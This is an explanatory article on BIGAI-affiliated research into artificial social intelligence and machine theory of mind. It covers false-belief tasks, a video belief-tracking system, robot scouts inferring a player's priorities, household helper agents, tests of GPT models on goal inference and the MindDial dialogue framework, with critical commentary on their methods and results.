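# BIGAI's research on artificial social intelligence and machine theory of mind

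## What BIGAI means by artificial social intelligence

Artificial social intelligence is the ability of a machine to perceive social events, infer what others think and want, and interact with them. It is one of the main research subjects of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes BIGAI as an institute set up with state backing in 2020 that openly aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a person's abilities. BIGAI's *About Us* page describes the institute as a non-profit organisation affiliated with Peking University and Tsinghua University. Its slogan is "small data, big tasks", meaning that a machine should learn to do a great deal from few examples, as a child does.

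BIGAI's director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and returned to China in September 2020 to found the institute. According to the biography in World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), Zhu also heads Peking University's AI institute and a laboratory that BIGAI and the university created together in 2023. The research groups overlap too. Lifeng Fan, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu (the two Zhus are different people) co-wrote a 2021 paper from UCLA. Two years later, Fan listed BIGAI as an affiliation, Yixin Zhu listed Peking University, and Song-Chun Zhu listed both of those and Tsinghua. "BIGAI's research" therefore loosely describes work that began partly in Los Angeles.

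### False beliefs and orders of theory of mind

Much of this work depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour. Psychologists usually test it with a story in which a character has a false belief. If the belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting the facts, without considering what the character believes.

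Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, use a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. When Murat comes back for his chocolate, he will look in the drawer, because he doesn't know Ayla moved it. But when asked where he will look, most three-year-olds say "the toy box". They are reporting where the chocolate really is rather than guessing, since guesses would be split between the two places. Children begin to pass this kind of test at about four.

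In another version of the story, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but she doesn't notice him. Where does Ayla think Murat will look? The answer is again the drawer, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat knows where the chocolate is. The original question only required working out what Murat believes, but this one requires working out what Ayla thinks he believes, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind. Children need another one to three years to manage it.

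By this count, reporting where the chocolate is has order zero, because it requires no reasoning about anyone else's mind. A tester therefore can't tell whether a child who answers "the toy box" to the question about Ayla is reporting the facts (order zero) or what Murat now believes (order one). Arslan and colleagues separated the two with a version of the story in which the children's mother later finds the chocolate and moves it to the TV stand while both children are out. "TV stand" is then the zero-order answer and "toy box" the first-order one. Among 72 children aged five and six, only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 29% were zero-order and 65% were first-order, meaning that the child had considered what Murat believes but not what Ayla thinks he believes.

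### Three parts of social intelligence

*Artificial Social Intelligence: A Comparative and Holistic View*, a survey by Fan, Manjie Xu, Zhihao Cao, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu, presents their view of the field. It starts from the claim that social skills, more than skill with the physical world, distinguish humans from their closest primate relatives. The survey shortens its subject to "ASI", which most readers today would take to mean artificial superintelligence. It is dated 2022 but appeared on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so its account of what AI systems can do is out of date.

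They divide social intelligence into three parts, which Peking University's *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2023) describes in some detail. Social perception is seeing that something is alive or acting on purpose, and it takes very little to trigger. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched geometric shapes move and described a story, such as a hero saving a victim from a bully. The chocolate stories test the second part, theory of mind. Social interaction builds on both and covers exchanging glances, pointing, attending to the same thing together and cooperating.

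BIGAI's researchers consider social intelligence harder than physical intelligence because it depends on context. In their example, two friends, A and B, see a bicycle parked outside a library, and A draws B's attention to it. If both know that the bicycle belongs to B's boyfriend, A may be suggesting that they go in and find him. If both also know that B and the boyfriend have just broken up, A may be suggesting that they stay out. The bicycle and the gesture are the same in both cases, so better vision would not distinguish them. The difference lies in common ground, the knowledge that the two friends know they share. One could extend the example to a case where B has broken up with the boyfriend but A hasn't heard. B then has to interpret the gesture in light of A's outdated belief, as in the chocolate problem.

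The survey reviews the cognitive science and then the computer models, and the authors find shortcomings in both. Psychologists and neuroscientists have many ways to study theory of mind but still lack a full account of what it consists of, how people use it and what the brain contributes. Conventional algorithms perform poorly in situations that are ambiguous, change constantly, involve several agents and show each participant only part of what is going on. The authors add that improving one component often fails to improve the whole.

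They therefore recommend open, interactive environments in which a system can deal with others, rather than fixed datasets, which offer only recorded examples. They want models to learn as people do, throughout their working life, on many tasks at once, from one or a few examples, and with some ability to learn how to learn. They also want models to have human-like biases built in, meaning assumptions that a learner brings to the data before seeing any. The human readiness to see purpose in moving shapes would be one. All of these recommendations reflect a more general one, that the most promising route is to reproduce faithfully how people interact with each other and with their surroundings. This advice to imitate people is more contestable than the calls for better environments and learning from fewer examples, which few AI researchers would oppose.

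The groups took up the point about environments in their own work. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating general AI through physical and social interaction in a changing environment. By 2025 the groups had moved on to simulating whole populations, including a virtual society modelled on a technology district in Wuhan, as Peking University's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) describes.

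### A system that tracks five minds

An earlier system shows how the three parts can work together. In *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* (2021), Fan, Qiu and colleagues, then all at UCLA, described software that analyzes video of two people communicating without words and estimates what each believes. "Triadic" refers to the two people and the thing they are both looking at.

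Depth cameras filmed the scene from outside, and the two participants wore glasses that recorded it from their own viewpoints. One pair also tracked eye movements. For the perceptual part, the software uses these recordings to extract each person's position, posture and gaze direction, and the location and type of each object. It then divides the video into segments and labels each as one of three kinds of event: no communication, attention following (one person watches the other, who does not reciprocate) or joint attention (both attend to the same thing and both know it). These labels cover social interaction, at least as an onlooker sees it.

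Theory of mind comes in with what Fan and colleagues call the "five minds". At each moment *t* the system keeps a set

M(t) = {m1, m2, m12, m21, mc}

in which m1 and m2 are the two people's own beliefs, m12 is the first person's estimate of the second's beliefs, m21 is the reverse, and mc is a "common mind" holding what the two share openly. A belief is something very modest here: an object together with its attributes, such as its location. Each mind is a list of these, and an entry can change in only four ways. An object can *occur* (the person becomes aware of it), *update* (the person learns that it has moved, say), *disappear* (the person loses track of it) or stay as it was, which the authors label *null*.

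The chocolate story shows how the kind of event decides which minds change. Suppose that Ayla moves the chocolate under three different conditions:

| Mind | Murat is away (no communication) | Murat watches unnoticed (attention following) | Both watch and both know it (joint attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayla's own | update | update | update |
| Murat's own | null | update | update |
| Ayla's estimate of Murat's | null | null | update |
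| Murat's estimate of Ayla's | null | update | update |
| Common mind | null | null | update |

Fan and colleagues call the two people's own beliefs "first-order" and their estimates of each other's beliefs "second-order". This is the same way of counting as in the chocolate story, because the software, like the child who hears the story, is an onlooker. Murat's view of the chocolate has order zero for Murat, but for an onlooker it is first-order, and Ayla's idea of it is second-order.

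The common mind is meant to prevent an infinite regress. In principle, Ayla can think about what Murat thinks that she thinks, and so on without end, and many earlier models tried to compute or approximate such chains. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely go beyond one or two levels by default, and suggest that beyond that they rely on what is plainly shared. How people build up that shared part is less clear, and Fan later set it as an essay question in a course reading list.

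To find the beliefs, the system searches for the most probable interpretation of the whole video. Each candidate interpretation gets a penalty score, its energy E, and its probability is proportional to exp(−E), so lower energy means higher probability. The energy goes up if the interpretation divides the video into too many events, puts events in an order that was rare in the training data, or joins stretches in which people behave quite differently. It also goes up if the belief changes fit badly with who was looking at what, or make no sense in themselves, such as the same object *occurring* twice in a row in one mind. There are too many candidates to score them all, so the system divides the video into events step by step, keeps only the few best partial versions at each step, and predicts the belief changes once the events are in place.

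The researchers recorded 88 videos, totalling about 73 minutes, with 12 participants in seven scenarios. They told participants the task and which kinds of nonverbal communication they could use, but gave them no detailed script. Forty videos contain first-order false beliefs and 13 contain second-order ones. Volunteers labelled the belief changes and an expert checked the labels. The researchers kept 26 videos for testing. They scored predictions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses real changes or reports false ones. They averaged F1 over the four kinds of change so that rare kinds counted as much as common ones. The full system scored 0.375, the best of the simpler neural networks 0.244, and random guessing 0.102.

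These scores are low, and the comparison with the neural networks somewhat favors the full system, which learned from event labels as well as belief labels while the networks learned from belief labels alone. Over 99% of the labels in the dataset are *null*. If the test videos resemble the rest, a rule that always answered *null* would score about 0.25, because it would get one of the four categories almost perfectly right, and the neural networks did no better than that. The full system's performance drops as the minds become more nested, from about 0.44 for people's own beliefs to 0.35 for their estimates of each other and 0.30 for the common mind. The common mind is the most original part of the design, but the system barely beats the constant *null* answer there. Knowing the kind of event seems to help, since the average fell from 0.375 to 0.328 when the researchers replaced the inferred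 event labels with random ones.

In a second, more practical test, the researchers used the predicted moments of *occur* and *disappear* to pick still frames that summarise a video. When 33 people compared the results with summaries from three existing methods, they preferred the belief-based summaries by a significant margin. In one video, a man leaves a teddy bear on a desk and goes out, and a second man hides it in a bag. The first man returns, can't find it and spreads his hands, and the second man, pretending to know nothing, does the same. The system picked frames showing nearly all of these events, while the other methods chose clusters of similar-looking frames.

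The system cannot represent the pretence, however. The second man is acting on what he thinks the first man thinks he knows, which is one level deeper than anything in the five minds. The system also leaves out desires and intentions, so it cannot represent why someone would hide a teddy bear, and it only observes people. In 2022 an overlapping group went further, with robots that infer a person's priorities while working for that person.

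### Does human evolution show what a machine needs?

The survey bases its opening claim about primates on *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The children's much larger lead on the social tasks suggests that humans are not simply more intelligent in general.

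The social score averages three scales, and about two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees comes from one of them, social learning. That scale consisted of a single task with three trials, which required solving a problem after watching somebody else solve it. Children succeeded 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%. The gap was much smaller on the theory-of-mind scale, 65% to 40%. That scale tested following a gaze and recognising what someone was trying to do, and had no false-belief task. The result is therefore better evidence that small children are exceptionally good at copying than that they are exceptionally good at reading minds. Herrmann and colleagues also note that the children beat the apes on some physical tasks, those that required inferring a hidden cause without handling a tool. They suggest that what is distinctively human may be a grasp of unseen causes in general,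 with other people's thoughts as a special case.

Even if the claim about primates is right, it doesn't automatically apply to machines. Comparing children with chimpanzees can reveal only their differences, but a machine also starts without the abilities they share, including a great deal of competence with objects and space. The experiment may therefore show what evolution had to add to an ape, but not everything needed to build a mind from scratch. Herrmann and colleagues themselves note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet nobody concludes from this that dogs are closer to general intelligence.

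The same paper contains a better version of the argument. Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills matter because they let children absorb what their culture already knows, from language to arithmetic, and that most other human abilities follow from this. But a language model learns much of this knowledge from text, without early social skills such as following someone's gaze. It may even pick up some theory of mind. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *大语言模型的人工心理理论*, a review of the research on language models, found that GPT-4 passed theory-of-mind tasks at high rates and performed much as people do, though by fundamentally different internal processes. BIGAI's researchers had reported a less favourable result in *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which placed the GPT models they tested at order zero. If Du and colleagues are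 right, a system can reach similar results by a different process, which makes the case for the survey's advice to reproduce human interaction faithfully somewhat weaker.

Zhu would probably answer that results are not enough. In a 2025 feature that appears in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), Zhu says that today's popular models are not truly intelligent and that making AI more human-like calls for a framework modelled on the brain's top-down processes. Evidence about people is relevant to that aim, but the ape experiment doesn't justify choosing it. The survey also makes a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on evolution, that agents working together, including people and machines, will cooperate badly unless they understand what the others know and intend. This is hard to dispute for a machine meant to help people, and the example of the bicycle outside the library supports it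 better than the chimpanzees do. The argument leaves open whether the machine has to reach that understanding the way a person would.

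## Robots that infer a person's priorities from yes-or-no answers

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) deals with what a person wants, whereas the five-minds system deals only with beliefs. The paper describes a game in which three robot scouts estimate how much a person cares about each of four goals, learning only from the person's yes-or-no answers to the scouts' plans. "In situ" means that the scouts learn during the task, and "bidirectional" means that the person meanwhile learns what the scouts have estimated. The scouts are simulated, and the game runs in a web browser.

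Song-Chun Zhu set the direction of the research, but only part of it can be credited to BIGAI. The team did most of the work at UCLA and the University of California, San Diego, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some of the later analysis and writing took place while three of the authors were with Peking University and BIGAI.

### One round of the game

The scouts must find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, and they discover what a tile holds only when they get close to it. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks. These goals compete because, for example, a detour to pick up gold takes time. The right compromise depends on a value function, a rule that scores outcomes. In this task, the value function is a set of four weights that add up to 100%.

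Only the human player sees the weights. The game assigns each player one of seven sets: four have a single dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one values everything except the gold. The player cannot move the scouts or touch the map, and the scouts act without knowing the mission. Yuan and colleagues wanted this to resemble supervising robots in a dangerous place, where nobody can write down every priority in advance.

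The scouts start by assuming that each goal has a weight of 25%. In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, with an explanation in some versions of the game, and the player accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts then revise their shared estimate of the weights. A scout whose route was accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows. A scout whose route was rejected makes a new plan from the revised estimate and carries it out without asking again. If it asked again, the player could in effect steer it by rejecting routes until the right one came up.

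The scouts propose the routes that look best under their current estimate of the player's priorities. If bombs matter to the mission and all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, the player can see that the estimate is wrong and correct it. The scouts would usually learn faster by asking about whatever they were least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues argue that such questions make robots look unreliable and hide their current estimate.

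### What an answer reveals

The scouts learn from an answer in two steps. In the first, which Yuan and colleagues call level-1 theory of mind, the scouts treat an accepted route as evidence that the player values what the route achieves. If the player approves a route towards a half-explored circuit of devices, the weight on bombs should go up and the other weights down.

To make this precise, the scouts predict how the four goals would stand at the end of the game. Call the four predicted numbers f⁺ if the team's plan includes the route and f⁻ if it doesn't. If w is the current estimate of the weights, the plan is worth w·f, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The scouts assume that the player accepts the route with probability

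P(accept) = exp(β₁ w·f⁺) / [exp(β₁ w·f⁺) + exp(β₁ w·f⁻)]

The constant β₁ sets how reliably the player chooses the better option. At zero, the answers are coin tosses, and as β₁ grows, mistakes become rarer. After each answer the scouts shift their estimate in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

new w = w + η g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For a single route, g is β₁ times the difference between the features of the option the player chose (f⁺ or f⁻) and the average features the scouts expected. For three routes, the scouts add up the three differences. A surprising answer therefore changes the weights much more than a predictable one. A final adjustment keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

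This first step treats the player as someone who judges routes. But the player also knows that the scouts are trying to learn, and may choose answers in order to teach them. An answer then has a pragmatic meaning as well as a literal one. The pragmatic meaning is what a message conveys because the speaker chose it over the alternatives. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) gives a simple example. A teacher wants to point out one of three objects, a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone, and may use only one word for a colour or a shape. The teacher says "blue", which literally fits both the blue sphere and the cone. But a helpful teacher who meant the cone would have said "cone", so the student can conclude that the teacher means the blue sphere.

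The scouts' second step, level-2 theory of mind, applies this reasoning to the player's answers. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The scouts simulate the level-1 update for each combination and assume that a helpful player prefers the ones that would bring their estimate close to the true weights, w*:

q(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖w + η g(answer) − w*‖²)

The double bars stand for the distance between the estimate after the update and the true weights, and β₂ sets how consistently the player picks the most instructive answer. The scouts now look for weights that explain both why the player liked these routes and why the player gave this combination of answers instead of another. The new update is

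new w = w + η g(given) + 2β₂η² [g(given) − ḡ]

where ḡ is the average of g over all eight combinations, weighted by q. The last term compares the answer the player gave with those the player could have given. Calculating q requires the true weights, which are exactly what the scouts don't know, so they use the result of the level-1 update in their place.

At level 1, the scouts reason about what the player wants, and at level 2 they also reason about what the player expects them to learn. Yuan and Zhu instead assign levels to the teacher and the learner. A learner who ignores the teacher is at level 0, a teacher who takes such a learner into account is at level 1, and a learner who takes that teacher into account is at level 2.

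### A worked example

A simplified, invented example shows the size of the two steps. Suppose the only goals are time and gold, and the scouts currently weight each at 0.5. There is one proposed route, with features (1, 0) if the plan includes it and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The learning rate is 0.2, and β₁ and β₂ are both 1.

Both options are worth 0.5 under the current estimate, so the scouts calculate a 0.5 probability that the player will accept and average features of (0.5, 0.5). The player accepts. Subtracting the average from the accepted option's features gives g = (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5), and adding a fifth of g to the weights changes them to (0.6, 0.4). A rejection would have changed them to (0.4, 0.6).

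For level 2, the scouts use (0.6, 0.4) in place of the true weights. Acceptance leads exactly to that point, while rejection leads to a point at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 from it. A helpful player would therefore accept with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08)), or about 0.52. This makes ḡ about (0.02, −0.02), and the extra step is 2 × 0.2² × (0.48, −0.48), or about (0.038, −0.038). The weights end at about (0.638, 0.362).

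With a single yes-or-no question, the extra step always points the same way as the first one, so a level-1 scout with a learning rate of about 0.277 would have reached the same estimate without accounting for teaching. With three routes, the level-2 step can also change the relative weight of the three answers, but it still can't turn an acceptance into evidence against a route. Any advantage of level 2 in this game could therefore come partly from larger steps, and only a direct comparison with a well-tuned level-1 scout would show how much.

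### The difference from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the established way for a machine to work out what someone wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function and learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse version starts from the behaviour, usually recordings of an expert, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. If the expert keeps avoiding a certain square of a grid, the reward there is probably low.

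The mathematics is similar to that of the scouts' first step. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses one version as a test case. In that version, the expert takes an action with a probability that rises with the action's expected long-run reward, and the learner adjusts its estimate of the rewards until the demonstrated actions become probable. Level 1 does the same with acceptances and rejections in place of actions.

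Inverse reinforcement learning, however, usually works offline, from many demonstrations recorded beforehand. The scouts got about 16 rounds of answers, or just under 50 yeses and noes, and had to act on them at once. The player couldn't move on the map, so couldn't have demonstrated anything, and the scouts' own proposals determined which questions the player answered. The second step also makes sense only when the person knows that a machine is learning from the answers, since an expert who is simply doing a job doesn't choose actions in order to teach.

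### Explanations helped the scouts learn

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on students from the two Californian universities and analysed data from 135 of them, in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. A second also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, for instance that it was among the fastest the scouts had considered. The third also got a full explanation, which added the drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. The explanation software chose its sentence templates partly based on how satisfied the player had been with earlier ones, and shortened messages it had already given.

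The researchers measured value alignment, meaning agreement between the scouts' estimate and the weights the player was given, by comparing the two resulting rankings of the four goals. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of goals, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they are opposite. Every second round, they also asked players to guess the scouts' current estimate.

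| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' ranking against the true one | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| When players' guesses about the scouts settled | no improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

If no goals are tied, these correlations mean that the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The scouts' estimates settled by 25% of the game, after about four rounds or a dozen answers. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* describes the robots as aligned with the player by then. That description is generous, because a quarter or more of the pairs were typically still in the wrong order. The correlations also don't reflect how far apart the weights are, so scouts could rank the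 goals correctly and still badly underestimate a dominant one.

All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the explanations must have had their effect by changing the players' answers. A route drawn on a half-hidden map doesn't show what the route is for. The level-1 formula assumes that the player judges a route by its effect on the four goals, and players who knew those effects probably came closer to doing so.

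Players given full explanations understood the scouts better than those given brief ones, but there was no significant difference in how well their scouts learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that eight possible answers may be too few to express what they had understood. The groups' trust in the scouts did not differ either, perhaps because the scouts reached their destination whatever the player did.

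The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, leaving 148 players, and then dropped 13 whose alignment scores were unusually high or low. Seven of those 13 were in the full-explanation group. Removing people because of their score on the outcome being measured reduces the spread within groups and can make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### The assumptions behind the result

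The experiment tested explanations, not theory of mind, because the learning algorithm never varied. The main article does not compare level-1 and level-2 scouts, so it provides no evidence that reasoning about the player's teaching improved the scouts' estimates.

The closest thing to such a comparison is in the 2021 work by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, which introduced the level-2 update. Twenty students taught a simulated learner which squares of a small grid were good or bad by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. Each student taught two learners, one that took the arrows at face value and one that assumed the student was choosing them to help. The second learner's estimates were significantly closer to the true rewards. When the researchers replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random, the second learner lost its advantage and its results became much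 more erratic, because it inferred intentions from choices that had none. This supports the general idea, but the task was different and used richer messages than yes and no.

The scouts' inferences depend on the assumption that the player is cooperative. If a player were bored or confused, the level-2 update would lead the scouts to read too much into the answers. Deliberate obstruction is less of a problem if the learner knows about it. In another test, a simulated teacher always chose the least helpful example, and a learner set to expect unhelpful examples still made steady progress. The scouts have no such knowledge and treat every player as helpful.

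The designers also fixed the four goals in advance and gave the scouts a correct list of them. A player who cared about something else, such as keeping the scouts away from danger, could express it only through answers that the scouts would attribute to time, bombs, exploration or gold. The game assigned the weights instead of using the players' own values. This made accuracy measurable, but it meant the scouts were not tested with a person who is undecided or changes their mind. The designers built the scouts to plan by whatever weights they infer, so the experiment does not test whether understanding someone's values leads a machine to adopt them.

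Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance for later work. Scouts with a better estimate of the person's priorities should make better compromises between the goals, but the article doesn't report whether they did.

### Helping in the household

According to BIGAI, the researchers said they wanted to move on to physical robots and to machines that help one person with many tasks, such as household chores. Two later projects involving the institute cover parts of that plan.

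*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for what the person is able to do, which the scout game leaves out. In its simulated kitchens, a character tries to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy up, but may be unable to reach a high shelf, lift a heavy object or open a door. A helper watches and estimates both the character's current goal and these abilities. In training, the helper earned 20 points for completing one of the character's goals but lost 30 if the character could have completed it alone. If the character can't open the microwave, the trained helper opens it and leaves the rest to the character, while a version trained without the penalty also switches the microwave off.

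In tasks that the character could not finish alone, the pair succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% when GPT-3.5 was the helper and 59% when the helper was a planner that knew the character's true goal. Cao and colleagues also ran a kind of comparison that the scout article lacks. At an earlier stage of training, removing the information about abilities lowered success from 42% to 37%, so modelling the person helped modestly. The penalty represents the annoyance of unwanted help, but no people took part, so it remains untested whether real users would be annoyed by such help or value this helper's restraint.

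Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed list of goals in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*. Their system infers household preferences, such as laying things flat instead of stacking them, from direct instructions and from people's adjustments to a robot's work. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, puts each preference into words and uses it to plan later tasks. Other software checks that the objects will fit and not fall.

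In simulated table-tidying with everyday objects, the similarity between the preference the system wrote down and the real one was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.39 when the researchers removed the material on learning preferences from the model's prompt. The score for applying the preference to new scenes fell much less, from 93 to 89, which suggests that the model relied mostly on its general knowledge of how people arrange things. With plain boxes and cylinders, where such knowledge is little help, the score fell from 85 to 67. Plans became less logical as the number of objects grew, and the model sometimes invented actions that the robot didn't have. Li and colleagues also had a real robot arm tidy a table and carry a preference over to a new arrangement, but they give no success rate.

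## Testing whether language models understand other people's goals

Li and colleagues' household system relied on a language model to put people's preferences into words. Wang and colleagues, from BIGAI, Peking University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, tested how well such models understand what people want. Ordinary planning means choosing actions to reach a goal. In their inverse reasoning task, the test-taker sees someone's actions and must infer the goal. In inverse inverse planning, the test-taker has a goal and must choose actions that let an observer infer it.

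### Food trucks and restaurants

The inverse reasoning task takes place on a campus of 5 by 5 squares, where four of five food trucks park each day. A walker who can see only the neighbouring squares goes looking for lunch. In one trial, the walker passes truck Z, continues until they have seen all four trucks, and then goes back to Z. They evidently prefer Z to the other three. But if Z were their favourite of all five, they would have stopped there the first time, so they were hoping for truck N, which didn't come that day. The correct order of preference is N, then Z, then the other three in an unknown order.

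Other trials provide less information about the walker's preferences. If the walker stops before seeing every truck, they have found their favourite, but the rest of their ranking is unknown. Even a walker who sees all four and takes the last one might have liked N better.

In the inverse inverse planning task, Carol wants a hamburger, and David watches to see whether she will go to the hamburger restaurant or the café. She should make her choice clear as early as possible without walking much further than necessary. Test-takers pick one of four routes. *Shortest* goes straight to the hamburger restaurant, and *Avoidant* keeps away from the café even if that takes longer. *Reversed* goes to the café first and then leaves it. *Hybrid* veers away from the café early and then turns back towards the goal, which adds little distance. Wang and colleagues consider *Hybrid* the best answer. They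 offered ready-made routes because GPT-4 was bad at planning its own on a grid.

### The recursive model

A single chain of inferences describes both tasks, with the walker and the observer taking turns. Let h be what the walker wants and γ the route. At order 0 the walker simply acts, and P₀(γ | h) is the probability of each route given the goal. The next two steps are

P₁(h | γ) ∝ P₀(γ | h) P(h)

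P₂(γ | h) ∝ P₁(h | γ) P(γ)

At order 1, the observer infers the goal from the route, starting from P(h), the prior probability of each goal. At order 2, the walker favours routes from which such an observer would infer the right goal. The term P(γ) is proportional to exp(−α|γ|), where |γ| is the length of the route and α measures how strongly the walker prefers shorter routes. The parameter β sets how much more an early signal counts than a late one. This reasoning can continue to higher orders.

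Suppose, for illustration, that people who want hamburgers take the straight road 75% of the time and otherwise swerve away from the café, while people who want coffee take the straight road 95% of the time. If David thinks both goals are equally likely, he will infer that a walker on the straight road has a 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.95) = 44% chance of wanting hamburgers, and that one who swerves has a 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 83% chance. If distance doesn't matter to Carol, she will swerve with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.44), or about 65%. But if swerving adds two squares and α is 0.5, the weight on swerving shrinks by a factor of exp(−1), and she takes the straight road 59% of the time, even though she is still considering what David will infer.

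### People and GPT models compared

The researchers recruited 75 people. Judging by the number of answers, 44 read the problems as text and 31 also saw images. Each person ranked trucks in six trials and chose routes in four, then did two more of each after seeing a worked example. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 answered all 487 truck problems and 500 route problems as text, with and without an example.

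The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the trucks:

| | Favourite truck | Order of the trucks present | Full ranking | Full ranking, after an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 66 | 60 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 72 | 64 | 21 | 41 |
| People, text | 75 | 70 | 48 | 64 |
| People, images | 74 | 61 | 43 | 67 |

GPT-4 was close to people at naming the favourite, and after an example it did better than they did (91%, against 84% and 87%). This is weak evidence of understanding, because naming the truck where the walker stopped is often enough to get the right answer. The full ranking separates the groups much more clearly, since it can depend on reasoning about the truck that isn't there. An example helped people with every kind of truck problem, but it helped GPT-4 only with problems of the same kind as the example.

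In the route task, people generally preferred *Hybrid*, while the GPT-4 models strongly tended to choose *Shortest*. After an example, people chose *Shortest* much less often, but the GPT models' choices hardly changed.

### What "order 0" means here

Wang and colleagues concluded that the GPT models reached only order 0, while people reached order 2 or higher. The researchers count orders as in the chocolate story, so a test-taker at order 0 does not consider anyone else's mind.

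They inferred these orders from each group's preferred route. A preference for *Hybrid* counted as order 2 or higher, because it requires anticipating the observer. They also fitted their model to the choices of individual people and of the GPT models, which gave estimates of traits such as the dislike of long routes, but not of the order.

This is an unreliable way to assign an order. With the order fixed at 2, the researchers' own model can produce any of the four routes, depending on its parameters. As in the example of Carol, someone who chooses *Shortest* may have thought about the observer and decided against a detour. GPT-4 often chose *Reversed*, which the researchers classify as showing an ability to switch perspectives. GPT-4 also solved some of the truck problems, which their model treats as order-1 inferences. The experiment shows that the GPT models did worse than people, especially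 at ranking a missing truck, but it doesn't establish how many levels of nested reasoning about other minds they could manage.

The evidence that they relied on shortcuts is also indirect. It comes mostly from T5, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the tasks. After training on every kind of truck problem, T5 got 97% of the full rankings right. When the researchers left one kind out of its training, it got none of that kind right. T5 could also tell the four types of route apart 95% of the time without seeing the map, so a system could learn to recognise a *Hybrid* route by its shape alone. These results show that the problems contain shortcuts and that a high score after training would mean little, but not that GPT-4 used the shortcuts. If GPT-4 had learned to spot *Hybrid* routes by their shape, it would have chosen them more often. The better evidence about GPT-4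 is that it could not transfer what it learned from an example to other kinds of problem.

All of these results concern models from 2023. They say little about the models of 2026.

### MindDial: keeping track of who believes what

If a language model doesn't reliably keep track of other minds, one remedy is to make it write down what each person believes before it replies. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with MindDial, a framework they presented in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*. The team, which included Song-Chun Zhu, came from UCLA, Iowa State University, Peking University and BIGAI.

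In one task used by Qiu and colleagues, two speakers with private lists of friends try to find the one friend they share. Suppose Alice's best guess is Joe Smith, and Bob asks about Joe Davis. Before Alice's turn, a language model estimates her answer (Joe Smith) and what she should think Bob's answer is (Joe Davis). A second step generates a reply meant to resolve the difference. Both estimates contain "Joe", so only the surname needs correcting, and the reply is "No, Smith". Qiu and colleagues call the two estimates first-order and second-order beliefs, while Wang and colleagues would number them orders 0 and 1.

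The other task is a negotiation over camping supplies. Two speakers divide three units each of food, water and firewood, which are worth three to five points apiece depending on each speaker's private priorities. If they fail to agree, each gets five points. In the table, the first number in each pair is the result without belief tracking and the second is the result with it:

| | Found the shared friend | Agreed on a deal | Joint points in the negotiation |
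|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 25% → 28% | 24% → 62% | 15.3 → 25.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 36% → 45% | 70% → 92% | 28.1 → 34.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% → 24% | 80% → 86% | 29.3 → 32.3 |
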